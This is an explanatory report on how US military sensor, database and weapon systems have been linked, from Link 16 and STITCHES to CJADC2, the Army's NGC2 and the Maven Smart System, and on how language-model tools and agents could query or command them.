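# Language models as a connecting layer between separate military systems

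## What are the separate systems, and what would it mean to connect them?

A modern armed force runs on hundreds of computer systems. Some collect data about the surroundings, some store and sort it, and some aim and fire weapons. Most do one job for one owner, and for decades people have moved data between them by hand. Since 2017 the United States has built software that draws data from many of these systems into one place. More recently it has added language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so staff can query the combined systems, and to some extent direct them, in ordinary English.

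Command and control (C2) consists of the people, procedures and systems by which commanders direct forces. Sensors, such as radars, satellites and drone cameras, collect data on the surroundings. Effectors, such as missiles, guns and jammers, act on a target. Analysts and commanders work between the two. A stovepiped system serves a single purpose and exchanges little or no data with others.

### One observation, from camera to gun

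Suppose a drone camera films a missile launcher parked beside a wood. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) lists the steps between such a sighting and a shot: staff find a possible target, identify it, locate it, check that they may lawfully attack it, rank it against others, assign it to a firing unit, and fire. Probasco, who studies military AI at Georgetown University, writes that without modern software this process is manual and prone to error, from collecting data to granting permission. Units differ in the details, but in the older American arrangement, information about the launcher moved roughly as follows.

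The video goes first to a team of analysts, who watch it and type what they see into a report. The format of the report rarely matches the format of the sensor. According to the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *Winning The Counterland Battle By Enabling Sensor-to-shooter Automation*, an article on a US Air Force Reserve site, this regularly takes dozens of minutes, and new footage keeps arriving while the analyst types. The same article reports that in exercises at the Air Force's Weapons School, about 30% of the reportable intelligence contained some form of error. That figure includes errors of every kind, and the share caused by retyping is unknown.

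The report then reaches an operations centre, where it is one input among many. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the work there. Analysts assess data from multiple systems on multiple displays, then enter the result by hand into yet another system. Auditors and officers call this "swivel chair" analysis because the analyst turns from one screen to the next. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, mentions analysts who worked from printouts collected at terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel, founded the Pentagon's Project Maven to fix such problems. He recalls that gathering data took 97% of the time and left 3% for analysis, though this is the recollection of someone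 who built the remedy rather than a measurement.

Next the launcher goes on a target list. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that, for targets that aircraft will strike, planners have kept this list in Excel and briefed it in PowerPoint. Compiling it takes about 24 hours of a 72-hour planning cycle. Secrecy rules and poor communications often force each headquarters to edit its own copy instead of the intended master copy on a shared drive, and somebody has to reconcile the versions afterwards.

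Before the commander decides, staff must also work out whether the strike is feasible. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, planners used to collect facts separately from the operations and logistics staffs, then combine them in documents and slide decks. Some facts never reached a headquarters system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a target that needs four cruise missiles of a type that only specially qualified pilots may fire. A squadron has two suitable aircraft and two free pilots, but the squadron keeps the record of what those pilots may fire, so someone has to call and ask.

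If the task goes to artillery, the order ends up in the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), the software the US Army and Marine Corps use to direct their guns and rockets. Its development began in 1989 and it entered service in 1995, according to Defense News' *US Army seeks industry input for overhaul of aging artillery software* (2023). Formats can also clash here. During the Army's Project Convergence exercises, a terminal that relayed satellite data produced eight-digit grid references, while AFATDS used ten-digit ones. Until a software patch arrived, the operator had to "go in there and add a zero," according to a soldier quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pushing Data 'From Space To Mud'*. An eight-digit reference fixes a point to within ten metres and a ten-digit one to within a single metre. Padding the reference makes it fit the format but doesn't make the position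 more exact, so anyone who reads it later may think it is ten times more precise than it is.

Working with allies adds another conversion, because some of them use national map grids. The *Coalition Fires Quick Reference* (2025), a card from the Modern War Institute at the West Point military academy, tells operators to stop if coordinates arrive in a national grid, convert them to the common one, compare two points with a paper map, and send a tiny drone to hover over the spot as a last check. This is slow, but it means that the person transferring the data has also been told to question it.

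The systems were never completely separate, but staff still move some information between them by hand. In 1995 an article from ALSSA, a US military centre that writes procedures for use across the services, described a target such as a surface-to-surface missile passing digitally from an intelligence system into AFATDS, with no retyping. In July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco described planning that was still done by spreadsheet. In October, Williams (2026), in *At last, Army seeing progress in Pacific network*, reported that recent exercises suggested the Army and its foreign partners were "moving closer" to a single-screen data system.

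### Why the systems stayed apart

Much of the separation is a by-product of how governments buy weapons. Each US service writes its own requirements, runs its own programmes and defends its own budget, and GAO found that when money is short a service tends to favour its own equipment over anything joint. The Air Force flies both the F-22 and F-35 fighters, for example, but GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) reported that they could not share information with each other, in part because each came with its own communications system. The Air Force planned a relay that would connect both aircraft to command centres on the ground, then dropped the F-22 from the plan, partly because it expected to rely on that aircraft less.

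Contractors also made the systems harder to connect. Many systems store data in custom formats, and many have a proprietary application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. A government that does not control a system's API may be unable to connect anything new to the system without the supplier's help.

The people who hold the data can also be an obstacle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe owners, down to the level of individual units, who guard their records zealously and worry that outsiders will misread the data, find mistakes in it or miss its limits. The two call these concerns reasonable but want owners to address them by helping to connect the data properly instead of withholding it. A Pentagon review had identified the same obstacle twenty years earlier.

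Militaries keep systems separate on purpose to protect secrets. Command and control data often reveal where forces currently are or how an intelligence service learned something, so officials classify them highly and confine each level of classification to certain networks. The NOFORN marking bars all foreigners from access, and officials find such markings hard to remove even when sharing would serve the United States. Authority to classify data also does not include authority to move them between levels. Sharing a network with several allies requires agreements among the allies themselves. If the United States has agreements with both Australia and Japan but those two have none with each other, the three countries cannot share one network.

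Some links are deliberately narrow. On the coalition reference card, a Polish artillery system sends a fire mission to its American counterpart through a gateway between the two networks. The message has set fields for the target, its position, the ammunition and the method of control, and remarks are kept brief. The gateway runs under a policy written for fire-mission data. Engineers isolate a weapon's controls for a similar reason, to keep a fault or an intruder on one network from spreading to another.

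Deliberate barriers of this kind have a stated purpose, which anyone proposing to remove one can look up. A gap that two procurement offices left by accident may have stopped just as many faults from spreading, but there will be no record of that.

### Four degrees of connection

The Pentagon's current effort to link its forces, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), began with the slogan of connecting every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. Part of the problem is that "connecting" can mean very different things. Four of its meanings differ in what they let one system do to another.

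| Degree | What the link permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| See | Display of another system's data | A shared map of where friendly units are |
| Query | A request for particular data, and an answer | Reading the status of artillery units from AFATDS |
| Write | Adding or changing data in another system | Putting a commander's priorities into the software that builds the daily air plan |
| Command | Making another system, or the crews it serves, act | Sending fire orders to artillery through AFATDS |

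The examples come from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. The shared map and both AFATDS links exist; the link to the air-planning software is a proposal.

The risks change with the degree of connection. A fault in a link that only displays data can mislead a person, who may still notice. Queries add another risk, because a badly framed request can return a correct answer to a different question from the one intended. Once a link can write, a fault in one system can damage another system's records, and other people will read those records without knowing where the change came from. Through a command link, a fault can cause movement or weapons fire.

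Writing data to a system and commanding it overlap in practice, because the effect of an entry depends on what the receiving system does with it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest, for example, that software could send a logistics system updates that automatically trigger replanning. Such an update is nominally a change to data, but it is closer to an order if trucks take a different road as a result.

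A link's breadth and whether it requires human approval are both independent of its degree. The Polish-American gateway is narrow, carrying little besides fire missions, which are the most consequential messages. The link from the Maven Smart System, the US military's main data-fusion and targeting platform, sends fire orders to artillery units only after a person approves them. It is still a command link, and its safety depends partly on how carefully that person reviews the orders.

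### Language models, tool calls and agents

A language model is a program that can read and write language, computer code and database queries. Developers train it on a vast body of text, including web pages, books and code, and it learns to continue whatever text it receives. CSIS explains that this training makes a language model useful for many tasks, whereas developers often train or adjust computer-vision models on specialised data for one task, such as drawing boxes around vehicles in drone footage.

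On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It is not connected to a radar or a database, and its output has no effect until a person or another program acts on it.

A tool call supplies that line. Suppose an officer asks the model which artillery batteries within range of the launcher still have guided rounds. The developers have given the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The model responds with a short text in a fixed format that names the tool for battery status and gives the launcher's position. Ordinary software picks out that text, sends the request to the artillery system and adds the result to the model's input. If the software is carefully designed, it checks that the officer is allowed to see the data before sending the request. The model then writes an answer in English. The officer never opens the artillery software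 and doesn't need to know how it stores its records.

An agent is a language model that plans and makes a series of tool calls towards a goal, with each result shaping the next call. Given the goal of dealing with the launcher, an agent might look up the launcher's last known position, find batteries in range, discover that the nearest is out of ammunition, turn to the next one, and draft a fire order for an officer to approve. A conventional program could do the same, but a programmer would have to write out the sequence in advance, which an agent doesn't require. Palantir, whose software underlies much of the Maven Smart System, showed a simple version of this in a 2023 demonstration that CSIS describes. An analyst asked an AI assistant questions about an imagined battlefield, received proposed courses of action, and moved parts of the plan forward from the same window.

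A model's tools determine where it falls on the scale of connection. A model with tools that only look things up can query other systems, and adding one tool that submits fire orders would let it command them without further training.

### What the gaps held back

When systems are not connected, neither corrections nor errors pass between them. If one headquarters moves a site from the target list to the no-strike list, another may keep planning from its old copy, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that this can lead to civilian deaths or friendly fire. A shared database would deliver the correction at once, but it would deliver a mistake just as fast. A wrong coordinate that would have misled only the users of one spreadsheet can then reach every map, ranking and draft order that draws on the shared entry.

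Retyping data from one system into another introduced errors, but it also gave analysts a chance to notice them, such as a launcher recorded as standing in a lake. The Weapons School figure includes only the errors that ended up in the intelligence, not those that analysts corrected beforehand. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco favour connecting the systems, but they warn that officers may check less if they believe the software has already cross-checked everything.

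Separation therefore blocked both useful and harmful exchanges, and connecting the systems would allow both. The harmful ones are harder to predict. Staff have complained for years about the useful exchanges they lack, but nobody had a reason to record a fault that never spread beyond its own system.

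## How were military systems connected before language models?

During the Battle of Britain, operators passed radar sightings of aircraft by voice, which was slow and difficult. Aircraft kept getting faster, and by the late 1950s armed forces had data links that sent sightings from one computer to another, according to *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014), a guide by Northrop Grumman, which makes the equipment. Since then engineers have agreed on common message formats, built networks for single jobs, and written software that translates between formats. The Pentagon's newer shared-data programmes draw on all of this work.

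### Pairs and hubs

If ten systems each store data in a different format, connecting every pair directly takes 45 links. For n systems, the number is n(n-1)/2. Engineers can instead connect each system through one adapter to a hub, meaning a common format or a shared database. Ten systems then need ten adapters.

| Systems | Two-way links if joined in pairs | Adapters if joined through a hub |
|---|---|---|
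| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 12 | 66 | 12 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 |

Most American defence systems communicate in about a dozen software languages, a Lockheed Martin vice president said in *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026), an article in the US military publication The Watch. Joining three systems takes three links in pairs or three adapters to a hub, so an office that needs only one new link has little reason to build a hub. As more systems are added, pairs require more work than a hub. An eleventh system needs ten new links if every system is joined directly to every other, but only one adapter if there is a hub.

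A hub reduces the engineering work of connecting systems, but not the number of systems that can affect one another. Ten systems around a hub still form 45 pairs, and if the hub passes data freely, a fault in any of the ten can reach the other nine. Some of those pairs are systems that nobody would have paid to link directly.

### Link 16: a common set of messages

Link 16 is a radio network that American, NATO and other allied forces use to exchange tactical data. Its development began in the 1970s, and the US military started using it in the mid-to-late 1980s. All members use the same message formats, so they can exchange data without a central computer or a separate translation for each pair of aircraft or ships.

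If a surveillance aircraft finds the missile launcher beside the wood from the earlier example, its mission computer selects J3.5, the message for objects on land, and fills in the fixed fields. The computer passes the message to a terminal, the radio that connects it to the network. The terminal encrypts the message and waits for its turn to transmit. Link 16 divides each second into 128 time slots, and planners assign most of them to particular members of the network before the operation. During a slot, the terminal changes frequency every 13 microseconds, which makes its signal hard to jam. Other terminals on the same net receive the message, and their computers read the fields directly.

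A command aircraft can then send a fighter a J12.0 message, which assigns a mission and gives the target. The fighter can report its fuel and weapons in a J13.2 message. On the scale of connection set out earlier, Link 16 had therefore reached the command level decades before language models existed.

Each message number has two parts, one with 32 possible values and one with eight. That allows 256 different messages, some of which the standard leaves undefined. Northrop Grumman's list covers engagement orders, the state of airfields, the weather over a target, and tracks of aircraft, ships and submarines. It has no general message for which pilots in a squadron may fire a particular missile, which the planners in the earlier example had to find out by telephone. Members can also send free text, but a receiving computer can't process it the way it processes a fixed field.

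Link 16 also has limited capacity. A time slot carries 3, 6 or 12 words of 70 bits each, depending on how tightly the terminal packs them. At the densest setting, 128 slots a second carry 107,520 bits, which all members of a net share. Link 16 can send still images, but ordinary drone video often needs a million bits a second or more. The network can run several nets at once on different frequency patterns, but a terminal uses only one net in each slot.

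Joining a network also takes a lot of preparation. A system needs a terminal, encryption keys, a place in the network plan and a computer programmed to the standard. It must be within line of sight of another member or a relay. Changing the standard is harder still, because everyone who uses it has to adopt the change. The early American terminals used an interim set of messages that isn't fully compatible with the modern one.

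That rigidity helps somewhat with safety, because engineers can list every kind of fixed message that might arrive and test how their system handles each one. But a correctly formatted message can still contain a false position. Two aircraft may also report the same launcher as two separate ones. Link 16's J7.2 message addresses this duplication by identifying one track to keep and another to drop.

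### Cooperative Engagement Capability: one network for one job

Units on a Link 16 network mostly report conclusions, such as that a hostile aircraft is at a certain position and heading north. The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) instead shares the radar measurements behind such conclusions. The Navy developed it to defend groups of ships against aircraft and missiles. One ship's radar may detect a target that land, jamming or the horizon hides from another ship's radar.

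When a ship's radar measures the range and direction of a target, Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) equipment sends the measurement almost at once to the other members of a dedicated radio network. Each member combines everyone's measurements using the same software, so all of them should calculate the same track (the target's estimated path). If the track is precise enough, a ship can use another ship's measurements to fire at a target that its own radar has not detected.

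Such firing needs much fresher data than a shared map does. In a summary of tactical traffic, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, describe ordinary position reporting as a flow of short messages that can arrive about a second late. If one is lost, the next will probably get through. After a one-second delay, a missile flying at 300 metres a second is 300 metres from its reported position, which is too far for a ship trying to hit it. The summary lists cooperative engagement as a separate category.

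CEC requires more of its members than Link 16 does. Each needs the special radio and processor, and a combat system that will act on outside measurements as readily as on its own. Each must also know exactly where it is and which way its radar points, or two measurements of one missile can look like two missiles. CEC gives its members an excellent picture of the air around them, but it wasn't built to carry other information, such as stock levels, no-strike lists or a commander's plan.

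Fusing data this closely also removes a warning sign. When two Link 16 members report different positions for the same target, an operator can see that at least one is wrong. CEC members share both measurements and software, so a software flaw can give all of them the same wrong track, with no disagreement to alert anyone.

### STITCHES: translation without a common standard

Both of these networks require owners to adapt their systems to a design that others have agreed on. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded an attempt to avoid this. Its System-of-systems Technology Integration Tool Chain for Heterogeneous Electronic Systems (STITCHES) leaves each system's messages unchanged and generates software to translate between them. *Global interoperability without global consensus, a DARPA solution via the STITCHES toolchain* (Jones, 2019) argues that common standards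 suit stable technology, but forces constantly upgrade military systems to meet new threats. As a result, programmers end up writing links by hand even between two versions of the same standard.

The tool works from a graph, a network of points and connections. Each point describes a message or a field within one, such as the time of a radar detection. Each connection is a formula for converting one point into another. The engineers responsible for the two systems agree on that formula without needing anyone else's approval.

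In *STITCHES SoS Technology Integration Tool Chain for Heterogeneous Electronic Systems*, Fortunato (2016) gives the example of a sensor, a tracker and a display that keep time differently. The tracker's time is the sensor's time minus 17, and the display's time is the sensor's time minus 36. Nobody has written a formula from the tracker to the display, so the software searches the graph and finds a route through the sensor. It adds 17 to the tracker's time and then subtracts 36, so a tracker time of 100 becomes 117 and then 81. Once the software has found a route for every field, it merges the steps into a small program that does only that translation.

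Chaining needs about as many translations as a hub needs adapters. Nine two-way connections can link ten systems if they form a path between any two. But an error in one translation affects every chain that uses it. If an upgrade changes the sensor's clock and nobody corrects the formulas, the display will show the wrong time even though neither the tracker nor the display has changed. The engineers responsible for those two systems may never have spoken to the people who run the sensor.

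The chain can also lose information. Fortunato describes a new radar that adds a detailed signature of each target to its detections. Engineers can connect it to an older tracker by copying the fields that both systems have, but this drops the signature. The tracker keeps working, and its users may not know that better data existed. Translation also cannot supply a fact that the receiving system needs if the sending system never recorded it.

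As a safeguard, STITCHES lets engineers attach rules to a field, and a monitor blocks any message that breaks one. This could stop an obviously wrong position from reaching a weapon, but it could also leave a gap on a commander's screen. In Fortunato's trials on a single workstation, messages took at most about two milliseconds to pass between systems, including less than one millisecond for translation. However, the trials ran with the monitors and message authentication turned off.

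Jones says that joining a set of systems with the tool takes minutes to hours, compared with months to years by older methods. Fortunato gives a more detailed estimate of days to prepare each version of a system, then hours to connect a new combination. Both were presenting the tool to potential users, and neither estimate includes the time that two organisations may need to agree on what their data mean.

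The tool has worked outside the laboratory. DARPA and Lockheed Martin used it to pass data between a ground station and aircraft in flight (Iriarte, *Skunk Works, DARPA team demo key capabilities in SoSITE program*, 2018). Two years later, the Air Force used it in a demonstration with live aircraft, ships and air defence batteries (ASDNews, *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time*, 2020). These were planned events with selected systems, which is different from maintaining hundreds of translations as every system changes.

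### From JADC2 to CJADC2

The 2020 demonstration was part of the Advanced Battle Management System, the Air Force's contribution to a much larger effort called Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), whose goals the Pentagon had set out in 2019. "Joint" means that several US services take part, and the domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. In January 2020 the Deputy Secretary of Defense created a team from across the department to coordinate the work. The Army pursued JADC2 through its Project Convergence exercises and the Navy through Project Overmatch.

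A strategy and an implementation plan followed in March 2022. In 2023 the Pentagon added "Combined", its word for forces of more than one country, making the present name CJADC2. Demarest (2023) reported in *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials* that officials wanted to signal that American forces operate and fight alongside allies all the time.

In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced that the department had achieved a "minimum viable" version of CJADC2. It grew out of the Global Information Dominance Experiments, according to *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024). In these trials, held about every three months, staff combine live data from existing networks in new ways. US Central Command told GAO that methods from one trial let it identify and act on ten times as many targets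 in a day. This self-reported figure does not measure how many of the targets were correctly identified.

CJADC2 is a concept rather than a piece of equipment. The coordinating team described it in briefings as having no single defined end state, which makes it hard to say how much of it exists. In October 2024 the team produced a clearer list of 12 functions the connected systems should perform, such as following targets across domains, generating courses of action and sharing data with allies.

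GAO's April 2025 audit found that the list still gave the department no framework for choosing investments or tracking progress. The Pentagon had asked for more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 in the 2025 budget year. Officials at several of the 11 combatant commands, which run US military operations, could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. GAO concluded that the services and commands were working largely in isolation and might be solving problems others had already solved.

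The audit gives eight examples of data-sharing projects at eight different commands. Several of these are hubs of a kind, and each may save its own command a lot of work. But the hubs would then have to be connected to each other, and joining eight hubs directly would take 28 links. Pentagon officials told GAO that the department would not have a single data repository or integration layer. They planned to connect data that stays in separate systems.

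Secrecy was among the worst obstacles. Officials told GAO that a database critical to cooperation among Australia, Britain and the United States was marked NOFORN, which shuts out Australia and Britain. The officials knew of nobody working to fix excessive classification, and CJADC2's leaders said the problem was outside their authority. Staff in several organisations also worried about relying on one contractor's software, because switching suppliers later could be costly.

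GAO recommended that the Pentagon build the missing framework, share lessons from its experiments, and identify and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon fully accepted the last two recommendations. It partly accepted the first, replying that its process for managing related programmes as a group would provide the oversight. GAO still listed all three recommendations as open in July 2026.

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (July 2025) found that the department was making progress and already sharing classified information with allied partners, but over separate networks. CJADC2 aims to let every approved partner view and act on data from every other partner's command systems, which separate networks don't allow.

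Reaching that aim would require a different kind of security. A conventional network protects its boundary and largely trusts those inside it. The Pentagon wants to label each piece of data so that software can check whether a user may open it, wherever it is stored. The Inspector General found that the department had no standard way to assess the risk of this approach, and that its plan might not comply with existing rules on sharing information with foreigners. The Air Force was building an environment for this purpose but had not defined what the first usable version must do.

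By the time the evaluation appeared, the department had approved a method for assessing the risk, and the Inspector General closed that recommendation. Officials had agreed to define the first usable version and to set common rules for labelling data, but had not yet done either. The Watch describes 2025 as the year CJADC2 moved from experiments towards operational use, citing exercises with Canada, Britain and other allies. Exercises show that partners can connect for an event, but the auditors were asking about permanent arrangements.

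### The Army's new layers

The Army's largest current attempt to connect its systems is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which combines new communications equipment with a shared source of data. The Army divides NGC2 into four layers, and GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit published in August, added up the budget request for each layer.

| Layer | What it provides | Requested for fiscal year 2026 |
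|---|---|---|
| Transport | Radios and satellite links that move data | $1,742 million |
| Infrastructure | Servers and cloud computing that store and process data | $1,211 million |
| Data | A common source from which applications read and to which they write | $140 million |
| Application | The maps and tools that soldiers use | $215 million |

If a scout reports the launcher, the report travels over a radio in the transport layer to a server in the infrastructure layer. The data layer makes it available in a common form, and an artillery officer sees it in an application, on the same map an intelligence officer is using. Separate kinds of information come together in the data layer, but it accounts for only about 4% of the money requested, while transport and infrastructure account for almost 90%.

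The Army began with two versions of the software. Anduril, a defence technology company, led the work at the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, and Lockheed Martin led it at the 25th in Hawaii. On 22 June 2026 the Army chose a common data baseline for both divisions (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). Anduril leads work on the baseline, which uses its Lattice software and Palantir's Foundry to move and combine data between front-line units and the cloud. A third company, Raft, supplies tools that convert data and keep a register of what is available. Lockheed Martin still leads the overall system at the 25th, and each division can have its own applications.

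Without the decision, the Army would soon have had two divisions whose data layers needed a translator between them. Because of it, both divisions now depend on the same few products. The Army still has to convert data, and after an exercise early in 2026, its testers listed smoother data translation among the issues to address at later events.

The Army's tentative goal is to give the whole NGC2 system to 11 divisions and four corps, the larger formations that command divisions, by the end of September 2032. GAO found that the Army had no schedule beyond fiscal year 2027 for when each unit would receive the equipment, and no estimate of NGC2's lifetime cost. Officials put the cost of equipping the 4th Infantry Division at more than $1 billion. At that price, 11 divisions would cost more than $11 billion, excluding the corps and any upkeep, though officials expect the cost to vary by type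 of division. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to produce the schedule and the lifetime cost estimate, and GAO asked for the first estimate with the 2028 budget request.

Meanwhile, the Army is expanding the system. In June it aimed to synchronise two divisions by the end of the year (Williams, 2026, *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year’s end*). In October it awarded nine companies contracts worth $93.6 million for applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). A week later, the head of the formation responsible for fielding NGC2 said the timeline would depend on the resources available (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

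Units will therefore have different parts of the system for some time. I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, is due to get all four layers, starting with software deliveries in October 2026. III Armored Corps in Texas is getting only the transport and infrastructure layers at first, Lawrence (2026) reported in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*. These layers replace a network that the Army began to field in 2004. Until the data layer arrives, the corps will have better radios and servers, but its older applications will still have to exchange data through their existing links.

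## How does the Maven Smart System join sensors, databases and weapons?

While the Army builds its data layer, headquarters across the US military already use the Maven Smart System for much the same job. It arranges data from sensors and databases into one set of records and displays them on a map, and an officer can order a strike from the same screen.

### From drone video to artillery

Project Maven began in 2017, when Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created a team under Drew Cukor to bring AI into military operations. American drones were filming more than analysts could watch, and some footage went unreviewed. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, an American data-integration company, joined soon afterwards and has been the main industry partner since, CSIS reports.

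The platform took shape at the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice. The corps began its Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2020. Its deputy commander told a conference that they were originally meant to find possible targets with AI and pass them digitally to a shooter (MeriTalk, 2024). Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, and at least 21 companies took part. Without the turn towards artillery, Maven might have remained a tool for studying images, but according to Probasco, the change caused friction with intelligence officials, who had planned to spend the money on analysis.

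Officials usually call the platform simply Maven, although Project Maven also includes other work, such as the models that recognise objects in those images.

### Bringing in the data

Maven drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024, according to *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The platform can take in drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, adds troop records and supply status to the list.

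This step replaces the separate terminals and printouts that analysts once pieced together. It also gives artillery staffs easy access to images from commercial and military satellites, which Probasco writes they don't have without Maven. Engineers can also add sources that the original design didn't include. In October 2021 other services and commands connected their own tools during an exercise, and the Space Force joined in February 2023.

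Taking in data involves only the first two degrees of connection, see and query, so it does not change the source. The hub formula gives 15,931 pairs for 179 sources, but this overstates how they can affect one another. Data from a source that only sends data can mislead people who work with the other 178, but nobody can damage that source's own records through Maven.

### One record for the launcher

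An ontology connects the 179 separate collections of incoming data through a shared model of objects, their properties, their relations and the actions allowed on them. Palantir's *Ontology building* describes how engineers create one by mapping each existing source onto objects, properties and links. Maven's own configuration is not public, and Palantir's public documentation covers its general platform, mostly with civilian examples. But the same mechanism can be applied to the missile launcher beside the wood.

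Suppose a drone feed shows a vehicle at a grid reference, an intelligence database lists a launcher in the same area, and a target list has a row for it. Engineers could define a "target" object type, with properties for position, vehicle type, time of last sighting and status. They would specify which field in each source fills which property. The launcher would become one object, linked to the video that shows it, the enemy unit that owns it and any battery assigned to fire at it.

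An ontology keeps a lasting record that many people can read and change, whereas STITCHES only translates messages as they pass between systems. The shared record replaces the work of reconciling conflicting copies of a list and much of the retyping.

Whoever writes the mapping now makes some of the judgements that analysts used to make. If an engineer fills the "time of last sighting" field with the time a report arrived, a day-old sighting will look recent to every user.

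The software also needs a rule for when an officer corrects the launcher's position and the feed then reports a different one. According to Palantir's tutorial *Getting started*, the user's edit wins by default, although some customers can choose to apply the most recent value instead. The default prevents a faulty sensor from overwriting a correction. But if the launcher drives away, the map could still show it where the officer put it, unless the engineers had planned for moving targets.

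### What users may change

Palantir's *The Ontology system* describes objects as the nouns of an ontology and actions as its verbs. An action type defines one permitted change, such as assigning a battery to a target. By default, users can edit new types of object only through actions, according to Palantir's *Permissions*.

Engineers can attach conditions to each action. Palantir's *Submission criteria* gives the example of an airline that wants only flight controllers to change a flight's aircraft, and only to one still in operation. When someone submits a change, the software checks the person's group and the aircraft's status. If either check fails, it blocks the change and displays an error message.

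A military version might let only an artillery officer assign a battery, and only to a target that an analyst has validated and that is not on the no-strike list. Planners working in a spreadsheet have to remember such rules themselves. But the software only compares records with other records, so an order to fire at a hospital can pass every check if nobody has entered the hospital on the no-strike list.

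The same system controls what people can see, down to single rows and columns of a table. Software agents get their permissions from a human user or from a project. Where edits go only through actions, a user needs only read access to change an object, and can create an object without being able to view it. This may suit someone who reports to a more secret list, but the person who made an entry cannot always check it afterwards.

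The changes described so far all stay inside the platform. An action can change an outside system through a webhook, which is a request that one program sends to another. The connection then reaches the write degree, or the command degree if the receiving system or its crew acts on the request. Palantir's *Webhooks* describes two ways to set up a webhook.

| | Writeback | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
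| When the request goes out | Before the platform changes its own records | After the platform changes its own records |
| If the request fails | The records stay as they were, and the user sees an error | The records have already changed, and the user sees no error |
| Number per action | One | Several, in no particular order |

Suppose a fire order goes to the artillery software as a writeback. If the artillery software rejects it, Maven's records don't change, so the two systems still match. But Palantir warns that the request to the outside system can succeed while the platform's own update fails. The battery would then have an order that did not appear on the map, and another officer might assign a second battery to the same launcher.

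A side effect can fail in the opposite way, so that the map shows a battery assigned to the launcher and the officer sees a success message, but the crew receives nothing. A well-built link would wait for the battery to acknowledge the order. How Maven handles this is not public, but Palantir disables webhooks by default and requires extra permissions to set them up.

### From detection to damage report

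Once the launcher's video is in Maven, computer-vision models search it and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst then reviews the label. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced such models for Maven, says they help analysts find objects faster and notice unusual activity in near real time.

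This replaces much of the watching, counting and typing that used to come first. To illustrate the scale, CSIS cites the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. A detection adds a record to Maven, so it reaches the write degree inside the platform, but it doesn't change anything in the drone's own system.

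The models work less well in some conditions. Soldiers told Probasco's team that one algorithm had performed worse as the weather changed, and that they had worked with the developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off when they noticed a drop in accuracy. Those soldiers could compare the labels with the images, but officers later in the process, who see a finished target on a map, have less reason to look at the image again.

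The map then shows the launcher alongside friendly forces and other targets, replacing the separate displays and slides that staff used before. Breaking Defense (2025) describes how NATO staff can look up a friendly unit's supplies, data on an enemy target and social-media reports of local unrest together. Previously they might have spent hours or days searching incompatible databases.

Most users can see and query data through the map. Their decisions also immediately become part of the view that everyone else relies on, according to Palantir's *What is an operational application?*. If an analyst marks the launcher as destroyed, planners elsewhere may stop looking for it. Maven also adjusts the display to each user's role and clearance, so two officers can see different things on the same map. This helped NATO members take part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023.

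When an officer selects the launcher, Maven can list the aircraft, guns and missiles available nearby. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and an algorithm can propose a ranking. Staff previously collected these facts from separate operations and logistics offices. Maven needs only queries to produce the ranking, but it can't account for anything missing from the records. If a squadron still keeps its own list of which pilots may fire a certain missile, an aircraft with no qualified pilot could rank first.

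The officer then chooses an option and orders the strike, which takes Maven to the command degree. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that going from finding a target to acting on it had previously taken "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reported that in September he put the number of systems replaced at "six, eight, ten". These are loose estimates, and a system that staff no longer use for analysis may still run in the background. AFATDS, the artillery software, still receives the fire orders.

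Maven's software can also work through older networks. A Palantir representative described a Link 16 message going from the company's platform to an aircraft's fire-control computer, after which the pilot only had to release the missile to confirm the engagement. *Special Report* (Rozouvan, 2026) also describes trials in which a soldier approved a target on a phone or tablet and passed it on. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence work, said a human stays involved but armed forces can decide, within the law, how much of the rest to automate. These accounts come from Palantir, which sells the software, and concern its wider platform rather than routine American practice.

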